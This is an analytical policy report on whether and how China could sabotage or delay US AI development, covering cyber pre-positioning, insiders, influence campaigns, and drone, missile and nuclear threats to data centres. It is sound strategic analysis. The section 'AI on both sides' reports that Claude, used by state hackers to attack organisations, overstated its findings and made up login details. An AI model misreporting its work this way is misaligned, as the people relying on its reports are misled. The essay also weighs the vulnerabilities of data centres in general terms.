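An anonymous review, *Analytical Evaluation Report (2026)*, describes the proposal in more detail. The proposal relies heavily on two new bodies, a Strategic AI Response Agency to speed up countermeasures and a National Intelligence Center for AI to watch for dangerous military uses. The United States would harden and disperse infrastructure and protect key people, but would not adopt MAIM's threats against rival AI projects.

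According to the review, Frelinger and Mueller reject an all-out race because it relies on too many assumptions. The United States would have to reach AGI first, gain a quick advantage from it and keep that advantage. Rivals would also have to refrain from preventive attacks, and society would have to cope with the disruption. If each of these five had an independent 80% chance of being true, the chance that all were true would be 33%.

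The reviewer's main objection is that AI might improve too quickly for resilience to work because, unlike a nuclear missile, an AI might design a better version of itself. By the time the United States had a countermeasure to one Chinese weapon, China might have moved on to another, so surviving the first would only postpone defeat. RAND research on resilience to AI accidents partly answers this objection. It suggests that in intermediate scenarios, even modest advantages in resilience could let a country that lost the initial race to advanced AI pull ahead later. That is somewhat reassuring if progress is fast, but probably not if it is explosive.

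The *Analytical Evaluation Report* also calls it contradictory to doubt that governments can detect an approaching AGI but expect the new intelligence centre to detect dangerous applications in time. A new missile or drone is easier to detect, however, because an army has to build, test and deploy it, which gives spies more to find than a change in a model's abilities would. The objection is stronger for cyber weapons, which may leave no visible trace until someone uses them.

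### What would make each side right

The case for MAIM is most convincing if automated research moves fast enough to frighten Beijing but slowly enough for Beijing to notice and interfere. Hendrycks and Khoja expect this research to take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave China time to act, but David Abecassis thinks it might take only days or weeks. The research would also have to depend on a few sites or supplies that China could disrupt repeatedly, faster than the developer could recover.

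The sceptics would be right if developers could keep moving their work to undamaged sites, or if the American lead stayed small enough for China to tolerate. They would also be right about sabotage if a recursion took only days, because China would have no time to respond. But resilience would then be a weak answer, because China, knowing it could not wait for proof, might attack early on suspicion.

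Fast progress combined with strong protection could be more dangerous than either side's preferred outcome. China would have good reason to stop the American project, but limited sabotage would no longer work. Its leaders would have to choose between accepting American dominance and trying something much more violent. This is the best argument for Hendrycks and colleagues' advice against protecting AI projects too heavily. The sceptics' answer depends on nuclear deterrence, which might well lead Beijing to accept American dominance.

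## Hacking, insiders and influence campaigns

China would need covert access to American AI infrastructure to sabotage it without starting a war. US agencies have documented in some detail that Chinese hackers have spent years inside American power, water, telecoms and transport networks. There is much less public evidence that they could disable an AI data centre or hold up a training run for long.

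### Pre-positioning in critical networks

Pre-positioning means gaining hidden access to a network in peacetime to be able to disrupt it later. The best-known example is the work of Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state-sponsored group that Microsoft exposed in May 2023. *PRC State-Sponsored Actors Compromise and Maintain Persistent Access to U.S. Critical Infrastructure* (2024), an advisory by the US cybersecurity agency CISA with the National Security Agency and the FBI, judged that the hackers were preparing for disruptive or destructive attacks in a major crisis or conflict. They had broken into organisations mainly in communications, energy, transport and water, and kept access to some for at least five years.

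The agencies inferred this purpose partly because many of the victims had little information worth stealing. The security firm Dragos, for example, found that the group had spent more than 300 days inside a small Massachusetts electricity and water utility. Salt Typhoon, another Chinese group, broke into telecoms companies, which have much more information of use to spies. In August 2025 CISA and its partners warned of a worldwide campaign for long-term access that fed Chinese espionage. Spies could also use such access to disrupt a network, but it is weaker evidence of a plan to do so than access to a small utility.

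The 2024 advisory mainly confirmed break-ins to IT networks, which handle work such as email and billing. To cut off power or water, the hackers would usually still have to reach the separate systems that run switches and pumps. The agencies thought the hackers were working towards that access.

American efforts to remove the hackers have had mixed results. In January 2024 the FBI announced that it had cleared malware from hundreds of routers that Volt Typhoon used to hide its activity. In August 2026 the Justice Department and the FBI seized the internet domains behind two hacking platforms, QScan and QTRouter (Justice Department, 2026). They said that a state-sponsored group called QTFY, employed by a company in Nanjing, had built and run both. The group's victims included NASA, the Federal Reserve, the Department of Energy and the Senate. *Federal authorities disrupt China-backed hacking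 operation targeting US critical infrastructure* (Jones, 2026) reported that court records also list power companies among the targets. On 8 October the Justice Department announced the seizure of two more Chinese tools.

The August case concerned QTFY, so it offers little evidence about Volt Typhoon. In late October, researchers at Black Lotus Labs described a new covert network that Volt Typhoon had built from hijacked devices. *Researchers uncover Volt Typhoon's covert, ephemeral network* (Kapko, 2026) reports that the group had used it to get into hundreds of critical infrastructure networks. The operation had run for three years and affected Energy Department facilities and utilities, according to sources cited in *China's 'Volt Typhoon' quietly built another hacking network following US crackdown* (DiMolfetta, 2026). Seizing the equipment that hackers work through makes their operations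 slower and more expensive, but it does not remove them from a utility's network, and Volt Typhoon seems to have rebuilt quickly.

Beijing denies all this. In 2024 a Chinese government agency called Volt Typhoon an American invention. But the *Wall Street Journal* reported in April 2025 that Chinese officials had indirectly acknowledged the intrusions at a meeting in Geneva the previous December, and had linked them to American support for Taiwan. The Americans present took the remarks as a warning, though the Chinese officials apparently did not say outright that their government was responsible.

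If the report is right, China built up this access for a war over Taiwan. China could still use it against AI infrastructure, but that would expose access it had spent years preparing for a purpose it may care about more. American defenders would start searching every similar network as soon as one went down.

In its latest threat assessment, the U.S. Intelligence Community (2026) called China the most active and persistent cyber threat to American networks and said it was still pre-positioning. It also said that if the United States intervened in a war over Taiwan, Chinese cyberattacks would probably cause "significant but recoverable disruptions" to the US transport sector. That forecast covers only transport, and the power grid might do better or worse. The assessment's sections on AI and cyber threats do not mention data centres.

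The assessment also does not name Volt Typhoon, although the 2025 edition did, as MeriTalk reported. BISI's *2026 US Annual Threat Assessment* criticises the omission. Montgomery and Yang (2026), in *What the 2026 Intelligence Assessment Gets Right—and Wrong*, complain more generally that the assessment hedges on specific operations now under way. The October findings support this criticism, since the group was active when the assessment came out.

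### What is known about attacks on AI companies

Most documented Chinese operations against American AI and cloud companies are thefts or attempted thefts. Chinese hackers stole a cryptographic key from Microsoft in 2023 and used it to read the email of senior American officials. Another group sent deceptive emails to OpenAI employees in 2024, apparently without success. A former Google engineer, Linwei Ding, took confidential files about the company's AI chips and data centres while working with Chinese firms, and a jury convicted him in January 2026. None of these cases involved disruption, and no public case shows Chinese hackers disabling an American AI data centre.

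The claim that Chinese hackers could disrupt US AI data centres often rests on their access to utilities. This inference is reasonable but involves several steps. The hackers would need access to the particular utility that supplies the data centre, and would have to get from its office network to its control systems. The outage would have to outlast the site's backup power, and it would not affect a site that ran on its own gas plant. The neighbours would probably lose power too, so an attack through the grid would be less discreet than one on the AI company's own network.

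*America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) makes the strongest public claim that China has already infiltrated American AI companies. Jeremie and Edouard Harris run Gladstone AI, which advises the US government on AI and security. Over a year, they interviewed more than 100 people, including laboratory researchers and executives, intelligence professionals, former special forces members and people who had run state hacking campaigns. They also visited a data centre with former special forces members. They concluded that all the leading American laboratories were "almost certainly CCP-penetrated" (the CCP is the Chinese Communist Party), and that existing and planned data centres were vulnerable to theft and sabotage.

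Outsiders can check only a little of this, because most of the interviewees are anonymous and the public version is heavily redacted. The public cases it cites, including those of Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, show that China targets these companies and sometimes succeeds, but not that it has penetrated every laboratory. Some of the other evidence is closer to gossip. One researcher, for example, described a running joke that their laboratory was the leading Chinese one because China was probably spying on all its work. People who believe this may well be right, but they could make the same joke if they were only guessing.

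*Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*, Perrigo's article in *Time*, also describes two incidents that Gladstone recounted to the magazine. In one, attackers stole intellectual property from a top American technology company's AI data centre. In the other, a failed attack on a single component could have put a similar site out of action for months. The article does not name the companies or the attackers. Gladstone's study also claims that an attack costing as little as $20,000 could disable a $2 billion data centre for six months to a year. Much of the delay would come from waiting for replacement parts, many of them made in China. Gladstone redacted the details of the attack, so outsiders cannot judge how likely it is to work.

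OpenAI told *Time* that the claims about its security appeared outdated. Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank, was more sympathetic to the study, noting that criminal gangs had hacked Nvidia and that Chinese intelligence is far more capable than they are. This is probably the best argument for the study's conclusion, because it does not depend on its anonymous sources. A laboratory would need unusually good defences to keep out an adversary that has been inside telecoms companies and government departments for years.

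Later evidence suggests that security has improved but still falls short of that. Harris and Harris say that most laboratories had tightened security somewhat since their earlier investigation, which ended in early 2024. Anthropic introduced stricter protections in May 2025, but according to its policy they were not meant to stop state programmes that targeted the company specifically. IAPS consulted 21 experts on cyber and hardware security and found that no security standard existed specifically for AI data centres. A company that fails to meet a high standard has not necessarily been breached, but it might not know if it had been.

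### Insiders

An employee already has access that a hacker would need months to gain. Harris and Harris consider this a serious weakness because many researchers at American laboratories are Chinese nationals, and the Chinese government is known to pressure people with family or money in China, including American citizens. The Ding case shows that an insider can take a lot before the company notices. But that case involved theft, and there seems to be no public example of China recruiting an insider to sabotage an American AI company.

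Sabotage is riskier for a recruit than copying files because it draws attention, and investigators would have a short list of people with the right access. An insider would probably be more useful for explaining how a system works, or for helping hackers get back in after the company removed them.

Nationality is a poor way to identify insiders working for Chinese intelligence. Suppose a laboratory employs 1,000 people with ties to China and two of them work for Chinese intelligence. Dismissing all 1,000 would remove the two, but also 998 people who had done nothing wrong, some of whom would take their skills to Chinese competitors. Beijing could also use money or a grievance to recruit someone without any ties to China. Limiting what any one employee can access or change would protect against both kinds of insider, though it would also slow research.

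### From access to an outage

Hackers who can get into a network may still be unable to disable it, or to do so at a useful moment. They can lose access when the owner replaces a computer or updates its software. They also cannot fully rehearse an attack on someone else's system without risking discovery. If the attack works, the victim and everyone else with similar equipment learn how it was done.

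How long the disruption lasts matters just as much. States have carried out few cyberattacks that visibly damaged infrastructure, and recovery has taken anywhere from about an hour to many months.

| Target and date | Usually blamed on | What stopped | Time to recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kyiv's power supply, 2016 | Russia | About a fifth of the city's power | About an hour |
| Ukrainian power companies, 2015 | Russia | Power to about 225,000 customers | Up to six hours |
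| Kyivstar, a Ukrainian phone company, 2023 | Russia | Mobile service for about 24 million people | About eight days for full service |
| Saudi Aramco, 2012 | Iran | About 30,000 office computers, but not oil production | About ten days for the main network |
| Viasat, a satellite internet provider, 2022 | Russia | Service for tens of thousands of customers | Weeks for some of them |
| Iran's Natanz enrichment plant, about 2009–10 | United States and Israel | About 1,000 centrifuges | Disputed, from months to about two years |

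The two blackouts were short because Ukrainian engineers could switch the power back on by hand, though the control systems took months to repair after the 2015 attack. Recovery took longest where the attack ruined equipment, as at Natanz and for some of Viasat's customers, who needed new modems. A cyberattack on an American data centre would therefore do the most harm if it damaged something that takes years to replace, such as a large transformer.

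An AI company might recover more slowly than a power company because it can't train models manually. The closest comparison may be manufacturers whose factories depend on their computers. A cyberattack in 2025, apparently by criminals, stopped production at the British carmaker Jaguar Land Rover for about five weeks. A war could be worse than any of these cases, with many attacks at once and too few engineers to respond.

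Still, even a long outage looks short compared with the American lead, which Wildeford and Delaney put at about six months. Losing eight days, as Kyivstar did, would use up about 4% of it. If each successful attack stopped a project for a week, China would need 26 of them to take away six months of work, and the developer would start looking for the intruders after the first.

Fully automated AI research would mean more progress lost with each day of downtime, but perhaps not enough to change this conclusion. If American research were going ten times faster than Chinese research, the United States would lose as much progress in an eight-day outage as China makes in 80 days. But China would make only eight days of progress during the outage, so the outage would delay the growth of the American lead and barely reduce the existing lead.

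National security professionals whom Harris and Harris interviewed described a more effective way to use the same access. China would wait until an American laboratory was close to superintelligence, steal what it needed to reproduce the work and only then start to sabotage the laboratory, in a way it could deny. A delay of a few weeks might be enough, because Chinese companies would be using the stolen work to catch up. China would have to recognise the right moment from inside the laboratory, and its companies would have to complete the model with far less compute than the Americans had. Even so, hidden access to a laboratory would be most useful to China in this scenario.

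### AI on both sides

AI could change these estimates by reducing the human work that intrusions require. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its Claude model to attack about 30 organisations and had broken into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80–90% of the work, with people stepping in for a few decisions in each campaign. Claude also overstated its findings and sometimes made up login details, so the hackers had to check its results.

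Models have since become much better at this. In April 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute tested Claude Mythos Preview on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a skilled person about 20 hours. The model completed the attack in three of ten attempts, and no earlier model had ever completed it. The simulated network had no defenders, however. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is Highly Vulnerable to Cyber Threats From China*, an overview from September 2026, says that such models reduce the time, labour and expertise that hacking requires, and predicts that China will match them.

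Defenders can use the same abilities. In August 2025, AI systems in the final of a competition run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, found 77% of the flaws that the organisers had planted in widely used software, and repaired 61%. They also found 18 flaws that the organisers had not planted. Anthropic at first gave Mythos Preview only to selected companies and maintainers of important software, so that they could repair their products before attackers had anything similar.

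This head start helps only organisations that install the fixes. The Council on Foreign Relations argues that the advantage will go to whichever country applies AI to defence faster, and blames American exposure partly on years of underinvestment in infrastructure. A leading AI company can check and update its software within days if it makes this a priority, but a small utility may have decades-old equipment and nobody employed to protect it. In July 2026, hackers gained access to the monitoring and control networks of water utilities in at least twelve states. *What we know so far about the hacking campaign* (Jones, 2026) reported that investigators suspected groups linked to Iran, which is a much less capable cyber power than China.

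AI is therefore likely to help defenders most at the AI companies and attackers most against the utilities around them. It may also make it easier to disrupt many utilities at once. Every utility is set up differently, so until now a state has needed many people who understood industrial equipment to do this, but models can supply some of that knowledge. AI can do little to speed up the manufacture of new electrical transformers, so a large attack on the grid would be harder to recover from if it damaged equipment. If an attack only switched equipment off, AI might help defenders restore service fast enough to cancel out much of the attacker's gain.

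Chinese hackers who rely on American models also risk being detected by the American companies that run them. Anthropic discovered the 2025 campaign because it could see what the group was doing with Claude. A group running a Chinese model on its own computers would avoid that risk, though its model would probably be several months behind the best ones available to American defenders.

### Influence campaigns against data centres

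China could also try to slow the American build-out by persuading Americans to oppose it. In 2026 several companies and politicians said this was already happening. There is good evidence that China-linked accounts have tried, but almost no evidence that anyone listened to them.

OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes a group of ChatGPT accounts, probably run by a private Chinese company working for provincial governments. The operators used the accounts to produce comments and cartoons saying that data centres were raising ordinary families' electricity bills, and accounts posing as Americans posted these on X. OpenAI put the activity in the lowest category of a standard scale for measuring the spread of influence operations, because it stayed on one platform and most posts got little or no response.

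In August X announced that it had found a suspected Chinese bot farm of about 200,000 accounts. *China is secretly fueling America's data center rage* (Walker, 2026) reported that about 200 of them, or 0.1%, had posted about American AI and energy policy. Darren Linvill, who studies online disinformation at Clemson University, looked for these posts by searching for an obscure hashtag in X's screenshots. He found 90 posts, all from January, and at least 59 accounts with no engagement, according to *X's Chinese data centre bots had almost no audience* (Stan, 2026). Linvill called the affair a "non-story" and thought X had probably suspended the accounts before they could gain followers.

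The two discoveries may be of the same operation. OpenAI's list of hashtags the accounts used includes the one Linvill searched for, and both sets of posts combined cartoons with links to local news about the same electricity auctions. If so, the public evidence for a Chinese campaign on X against data centres comes largely from one small operation that was reported twice. OpenAI and X's owner, Elon Musk, both have large data centre projects, which gives them a reason to publicise foreign support for their opponents. But OpenAI said plainly that the campaign had not spread.

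*Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research is Good Again* (DiResta, 2026) describes six Chinese and Iranian networks that targeted the 2022 midterm elections. They posted 705,864 tweets, 84% of which got no likes. DiResta warns that evidence of a campaign's effort doesn't show that it had an impact. She adds that a platform's data may show that accounts operate from China without showing that the Chinese government directs them.

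Broader claims of foreign influence have a different weakness, because they count much accurate material that did not originate in China. Alethea, a company that tracks online threats, found Chinese, Russian and Iranian media and accounts spreading criticism of American data centres. In *All Smokescreen, No Fire in Data Center Foreign Influence Claims*, Richards (2026) reviewed Alethea's examples and found that nearly all repeated American journalism or research, often for readers outside the United States. Alethea told Richards that its analysis did not try to measure impact.

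Industry groups interviewed for Axios' *China fueling U.S. data center resistance, AI groups claim* likewise admitted they could not say how many hostile posts came from China or its proxies. The largest audience they could point to was the 44,000 followers of the Facebook page "Indiana Life", which is run from Bangladesh. The report does not connect the page to Beijing, and people abroad often run such pages for advertising money. Kevin O'Leary, an investor in a planned data centre in Utah, claimed to have "irrefutable" evidence that protest organisers there were working for China. He later said he had no evidence and now faces a defamation suit.

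Americans have their own reasons to oppose data centres, including electricity bills, water use, noise and decisions made with little consultation. In a Gallup survey in May 2026, 71% opposed building one in their community. Separate University of Pennsylvania surveys found that opposition rose from 49% in February and March to 61% in August. The 90 posts from January, which hardly anyone read, could not have caused that increase.

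The opposition does affect the build-out. By one estimate, cited in a House committee letter, campaigns have delayed or obstructed about $45.8 billion of projects in Virginia alone, and O'Leary has reduced his plans in Utah. China benefits from these delays without having to cause them. But it cannot time them, aim them at a particular training run or offer to call them off, so they give Beijing little to bargain with. Exposing fake accounts is cheap and worth doing, but it would not resolve residents' complaints about bills and water.

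## Physical attacks on data centres

An attack that destroys equipment takes longer to recover from than most cyberattacks, but it is also harder to deny. Iran is the only state known to have hit large American-owned data centres with military weapons, which it did during its 2026 war with the United States and Israel. The damage shows how fragile these buildings are, but it is weaker evidence of what China could do to sites on the US mainland.

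### Iran's strikes in the Gulf

On 1 March 2026, Iranian drones hit two data centres in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business. Another drone landed near an AWS site in Bahrain and damaged it. Amazon at first said only that "objects" had caused a fire at one UAE site. It confirmed the drone strikes the next day, according to w.media's *Three Amazon facilities impacted by drone strikes*. Amazon reported structural damage, power disruption, and water damage from fighting the fires.

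AWS divides each of its regions into at least three zones, which are groups of data centres far enough apart that an ordinary accident should affect only one zone, but all within 100 km of each other. Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers* reports that the strikes took two of the three UAE zones offline, along with rented servers, file storage and databases. Banking, payment, ride-hailing and food delivery services in the region were disrupted, according to *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE*. Customers elsewhere noticed little, which Chan (2026), in *Iran's revenge*, contrasts with earlier AWS software faults that caused outages around the world.

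Amazon warned within days that recovery would be "prolonged" (Bloomberg, *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain*, 2026). On 15 September, more than six months after the strikes, it announced that it could not restore data stored only in Bahrain or only in one of the three UAE zones. It was still working on the other two UAE zones (Geo News, *Amazon says unable to reactivate UAE, Bahrain data centres*, 2026). Amazon was replacing the damaged infrastructure but gave no date for reopening (Haranas, *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*, 2026). Most customers had already resumed work in other regions, using backups or data they could still copy.

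The loss in Bahrain probably resulted from more than a single near miss. Capacity's *AWS Bahrain outage linked to drone activity* (2026) describes a second disruption there later in March, and MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Iran Threatens to Bomb $30B Stargate AI Datacenter in the UAE* mentions an alleged strike on Amazon's Bahrain infrastructure shortly before Iran's threat against Stargate. InfoQ's *AWS Cannot Restore Data Held Only in Damaged Middle East Availability Zones* (2026) reports that the damage eventually spread across several zones, more than Amazon had designed its services to withstand. Bahrain is therefore better evidence of what repeated attacks can do to a small region than of what one drone can do. The war may also have slowed the repairs.

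About a month after Iran attacked Amazon, another Iranian attack damaged an Oracle data centre in Dubai, according to the Modern War Institute, and Iran's Revolutionary Guards named 18 technology companies as legitimate targets. In early April the Guards released a video threatening the "complete and utter annihilation" of Stargate UAE if the United States carried out threatened strikes on Iranian civilian infrastructure, according to TNW's *Iran threatens to destroy OpenAI’s $30bn Stargate data centre in Abu Dhabi* (2026). Stargate UAE is a large AI campus that OpenAI and its partners are building in Abu Dhabi.

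This is probably the clearest public case of a government threatening an AI data centre to influence Washington. Whether the threat had any effect is unknown. A ceasefire was in place by 9 April, when Small Wars Journal published *Iran's Stargate Threat* (2026), but both sides had many other reasons to want one.

### What carries over to the US mainland

American data centres are built much like the ones Iran hit. Chan notes that AWS's guards, fences and cameras are meant to keep out intruders, and offer no defence against missiles. Anyone who can get a weapon to a data centre can probably disable it for months.

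Air defences might not prevent such an attack. The UAE has American-made Patriot and THAAD interceptors, but drones still got through. The US mainland has almost no permanent air defences around civilian sites outside Washington.

Distance protects American sites much better than the ones Iran hit. Those were only a few hundred kilometres from Iran, close enough for cheap drones. The nearest part of China is about 7,000 km from the US mainland, and very few conventional (non-nuclear) weapons can fly that far.

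An AI developer might also find it harder to recover than Amazon's customers did. A bank that needs a few hundred servers can rent them in another region, but a developer that lost several hundred megawatts of AI chips would have to look for replacements when few are available, even if it had saved copies of its models.

A few hits were enough to cripple AWS in two small countries, but the United States has dozens of large AI data centres. Epoch AI's figures imply that the five largest hold very roughly an eighth of the world's AI compute. Losing all five would severely harm the companies that use them, but the world's chipmakers deliver that much new compute in less than two months.

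The United States could become more vulnerable if developers put more of their compute in fewer places. The Modern War Institute lists proposals for American campuses of seven to eleven gigawatts. Even the smallest would have about a third as much power as all the sites Epoch AI was tracking in November 2026 combined. Many proposed campuses may never reach full size, and total capacity will have grown by the time any of them does. Still, if the United States trained its best models at two or three such campuses, an attacker would have far fewer sites to target.

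### China's long-range weapons

Until recently, the only Chinese missiles known to be able to reach the US mainland were nuclear. The Pentagon's latest annual report to Congress, *Military and Security Developments Involving the People’s Republic of China 2025* (2025), lists the DF-27 among China's fielded conventional weapons, with a range of 5,000 to 8,000 km. The missile can reach Alaska, Hawaii and part of the continental United States. In *China’s DF-27 Conventional ICBM & ASBM* (2025), Andrew Erickson of the US Naval War College points out that this makes China the first country publicly assessed to have a working conventional intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM).

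Most US AI data centres are out of range. Even from China's north-eastern border, a missile with the 8,000 km range that the Pentagon estimates would reach only the north-western United States and some of the West Coast. Texas, Virginia and the other three states that Epoch AI singles out are all farther away, and so is Colossus 2 in Memphis. The range is an estimate, however, and China could build a missile that flies farther.

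The Pentagon's list does not include the number of DF-27s China has. Each would be expensive and could carry only a limited amount of explosive, while the biggest AI campuses have several buildings. The DF-27 also has an anti-ship version. In a war over Taiwan, Chinese commanders would probably rather use such missiles against American ships and bases than against data centres.

Other conventional weapons would have to get much closer first:

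| Weapon | Reach from China, according to the Pentagon | What that covers |
|---|---|---|
| DF-17 and DF-21 missiles | 1,500–2,000 km | Taiwan, South Korea and most of Japan |
| DF-26 missile | 3,000–4,000 km | Guam and most of South-East Asia |
| H-6 bomber with land-attack missiles | 4,000–5,500 km | Parts of Alaska |
| DF-27 missile | 5,000–8,000 km | Alaska, Hawaii and part of the US mainland |

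Refuelling would let a bomber fly farther, but the bomber would still have to get past American and Japanese forces while crossing much of the Pacific. Submarines are a more serious possibility because they can approach undetected. The Defense Intelligence Agency's *Golden Dome for America* (2025), an assessment of missile threats, says that Russia can hit large parts of the United States with cruise missiles launched from aircraft, ships, submarines or the ground. It adds that China is beginning to field similar capabilities against Alaska, Hawaii and the West Coast. The public text does not specify which launchers China would use, and the Pentagon's list of fielded conventional weapons includes nothing launched from a submarine. A submarine also carries few missiles and has to travel a long way to reload, so it is better suited to a single raid than to a campaign.

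China's forces are much stronger closer to home. The Pentagon judges that Chinese strikes would probably be effective within 1,500 to 2,000 nautical miles (about 2,800 to 3,700 km) of the mainland. Even there, there is some doubt about how well China's forces would perform, because its military has not fought a war in decades and corruption investigations have removed several commanders of its missile force.

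Chinese military writings suggest that conventional attacks on the American homeland are at least an option. Erickson quotes a 2020 Chinese textbook for senior officers that predicts conventional missiles with global reach will become important to major powers. The Pentagon also sees Chinese military writers growing more confident about controlling escalation. Neither source mentions data centres, though, and China has milder ways to disrupt American infrastructure. The Pentagon thinks Chinese cyberattacks could disrupt a gas pipeline, for example, for days to weeks.

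### Mistaking a conventional missile for a nuclear one

American satellites would detect a missile launch within minutes, but they can't identify the missile's warhead. General Michael Guetlein, who runs the Golden Dome missile defence programme, told the Senate Armed Services Committee that China's ICBMs, cruise missiles and other long-range weapons can all carry conventional or nuclear warheads. The Pentagon's 2024 report listed a nuclear warhead as one option for the DF-27. An American president would have perhaps half an hour to decide how to treat an incoming missile that might be nuclear.

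The number of missiles would give some indication of China's intent. No rational Chinese leader would try to destroy the American nuclear arsenal with two missiles, and American submarines at sea would survive a much larger attack, so the president could wait to see what the missiles did before responding. But a small launch could still be nuclear, because a country might use one or two nuclear weapons as a warning or explode one high in the atmosphere to damage electronics.

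China could reduce the risk by telling Washington in advance that the missiles were conventional. It notified the United States before test-firing an unarmed ICBM into the Pacific in September 2024, so it evidently sees the value of such warnings. But in wartime a warning would help American defences, and Washington would have little reason to believe it. China suspended arms control talks with the United States in 2024, which leaves fewer chances to agree in peacetime on how to handle such a crisis.

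An American response could confuse China in the same way. China's DF-26 missile can carry nuclear or conventional warheads, so an American attack meant to destroy conventional launchers might hit nuclear ones too. China is also developing the ability to launch its nuclear missiles on warning, before incoming ones land. This would make its missiles harder to destroy on the ground but leave less time to discover a mistake. The Pentagon reports that China's satellites can detect an ICBM launch within 90 seconds and alert a command centre in three to four minutes.

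Missiles are a poor tool for delaying an AI project. Attacking only one or two data centres would accomplish little and still carry some risk of nuclear war, while an attack large enough to set American AI back would look much more like the start of a nuclear war.

China could destroy any American data centre with a nuclear weapon. Its ICBMs can reach the whole United States, and the Pentagon expects China's stockpile to grow from just over 600 warheads in 2024 to more than 1,000 by 2030. A nuclear explosion high above the United States might kill few people directly, but it would create an electromagnetic pulse that could damage electronics and power equipment over a wide area. When the United States tested a nuclear weapon high above the Pacific in 1962, streetlights failed in Hawaii, about 1,400 km away.

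Estimates of how the electromagnetic pulse from a high-altitude nuclear explosion would affect a modern power grid vary widely. The Electric Power Research Institute, which the power industry funds, concluded in 2019 that one explosion could black out a region of several states but probably not the whole country. The effect on AI servers is less clear. Washington would regard such an explosion as a nuclear attack. China says it would never use nuclear weapons first, and it seems unlikely to abandon that policy to slow an American AI project unless its leaders believed the country's survival was at stake.

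### Sabotage and smuggled drones

Sabotage by people already in the country would require neither a long-range strike nor a missile launch. Ukraine attacked Russia this way in June 2025, when it smuggled in more than 100 drones and used them against bombers at several air bases, one of them more than 4,000 km from Ukraine. The operation took about 18 months to prepare. Russia was at war and its bases had military guards, whereas American data centres have commercial security.

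The comparison has limits. Ukraine was at war and announced its success, so it did not need to hide its role. Parked aircraft are also easier to destroy than a large building. But an attacker could stop a data centre from working by cutting off its power or cooling, without destroying the whole building, according to *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026), from the think tank Brookings.

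An older American case shows how hard it can be to find those responsible. In 2013, attackers disabled 17 large transformers at an electrical substation in California and escaped. More than a decade later, nobody had been charged. Repairs took about a month, but the power company avoided a major blackout by rerouting electricity around the damaged site. The case is evidence that a small team can do serious damage, but also that the disruption may be small if the victim has spare capacity.

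US officials have trouble identifying who is flying drones near military bases. In February 2025 General Gregory Guillot, who commands American forces in North America, told senators that the military had recorded about 350 drone sightings over some 100 bases the previous year. Many operators remained unknown. Most may have been hobbyists, and the figure is not evidence of Chinese involvement. But if the military often can't tell who is flying over its bases, a technology company would probably struggle to identify drone operators near its data centres.

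There is no public case of China physically sabotaging an American data centre. The closest precedents involve undersea cables. In 2025, a Taiwanese court jailed the Chinese captain of a cargo ship for deliberately damaging one, but nobody has publicly proved that Beijing ordered it. The same doubt could protect Beijing after an attack on a data centre, particularly since many Americans have their own reasons to oppose these sites.

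Each further attack would make China's role harder to hide. If each operation had a 10% chance of exposing that role, one operation would probably stay secret, but ten would have a 65% chance of exposing it at least once. A single discovery would lead investigators to re-examine the other incidents, and companies would tighten security after the first few attacks. Covert sabotage is therefore much better suited to causing one well-timed delay than to a long campaign against the whole American AI industry.

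Causing a single delay could still be worth the risk if Chinese companies were about to catch up using stolen work, or if one site held most of the compute for an important training run and the developer could not quickly move the run elsewhere.

### American sites in the Gulf and Asia

American companies are building AI data centres abroad partly because power and permits can be easier to get there. Stargate UAE is the largest test of this approach. Its first phase, due in 2026, would use 200 megawatts, enough for roughly 100,000 Nvidia chips, according to a Reuters estimate cited by TechSpot. The project is supposed to grow to one gigawatt, within a campus planned for five. One gigawatt equals about 5% of the capacity that Epoch AI tracks worldwide, and five gigawatts equals about a quarter.

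Losing the UAE campus at its present size would do little harm to American AI as a whole. If the full campus were built and American developers came to depend on it for training, its loss would matter much more. This is the main reason the type of work done at an overseas site is as important as the site's size. Brookings notes that companies benefit from being close to the users they serve but can train models almost anywhere. A developer can therefore serve customers in the Gulf from a local site and keep its training at home without slowing down either.

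According to a Brookings paper, reinforced buildings, air defences and anti-drone jamming could make overseas data centres safer, but at a high cost. These defences may still fail against sustained swarms of cheap drones or attacks on the power supply, and host governments that promise protection may be unable to provide it. The paper is the first in a series and does not yet estimate how likely each threat is. Google's charitable arm funds the project, and Google builds data centres, though the paper does not obviously favour the industry.

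China could reach the Gulf, since its far west is less than 3,000 km from Abu Dhabi. But it buys a lot of Gulf oil and has good relations with the UAE, so Iran is a much more likely attacker. China might benefit from an Iranian strike on an American site without taking part in it.

Asian sites are more exposed to China itself. The Modern War Institute points to new data centres in southern Taiwan, which China could damage or try to capture during an invasion, and in Johor, Malaysia. Johor is about 2,000 km from the Chinese island of Hainan, well within range of China's conventional missiles. The Institute finds a direct Chinese attack on Malaysia hard to imagine, but thinks Beijing might press the Malaysian government to deny American companies access to their data centres. Such pressure would have advantages for Beijing over a missile strike, because it would kill nobody and China could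 reverse it as part of a deal.

Data centres in the United States are safe from that kind of pressure. Brookings lists other drawbacks of building abroad, including foreign laws that could force companies to hand over data and host governments that could use their control of the sites in a dispute with Washington. It also warns that the United States might take on new military commitments to defend sites abroad. An attack on American soil would be an attack on the United States, but Washington would have to decide how much to risk for a company's building in Malaysia or the UAE.

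### Damage to one site and a national slowdown

The estimates below assume that Beijing has decided to attack and accepts the consequences. They are judgements based on the evidence above, and none comes from a published model. A "national slowdown" here means a delay of several months to American AI development as a whole.

| Means and place | Serious damage to one site | National slowdown |
|---|---|---|
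| Conventional missiles, Taiwan | Very likely | Unlikely from data centres alone; chip factories matter far more |
| Conventional missiles, elsewhere in Asia | Likely | Very unlikely |
| Conventional missiles, US West Coast and north-west | Possible, in small numbers | Very unlikely |
| Conventional missiles, rest of the US mainland | Unlikely with weapons now known to be in service | Very unlikely |
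| Covert sabotage or smuggled drones, US mainland | Likely for a well-prepared first attack | Unlikely, and hard to keep secret |
| Nuclear weapons, US mainland | Almost certain | Almost certain in a large attack, at the cost of nuclear war |

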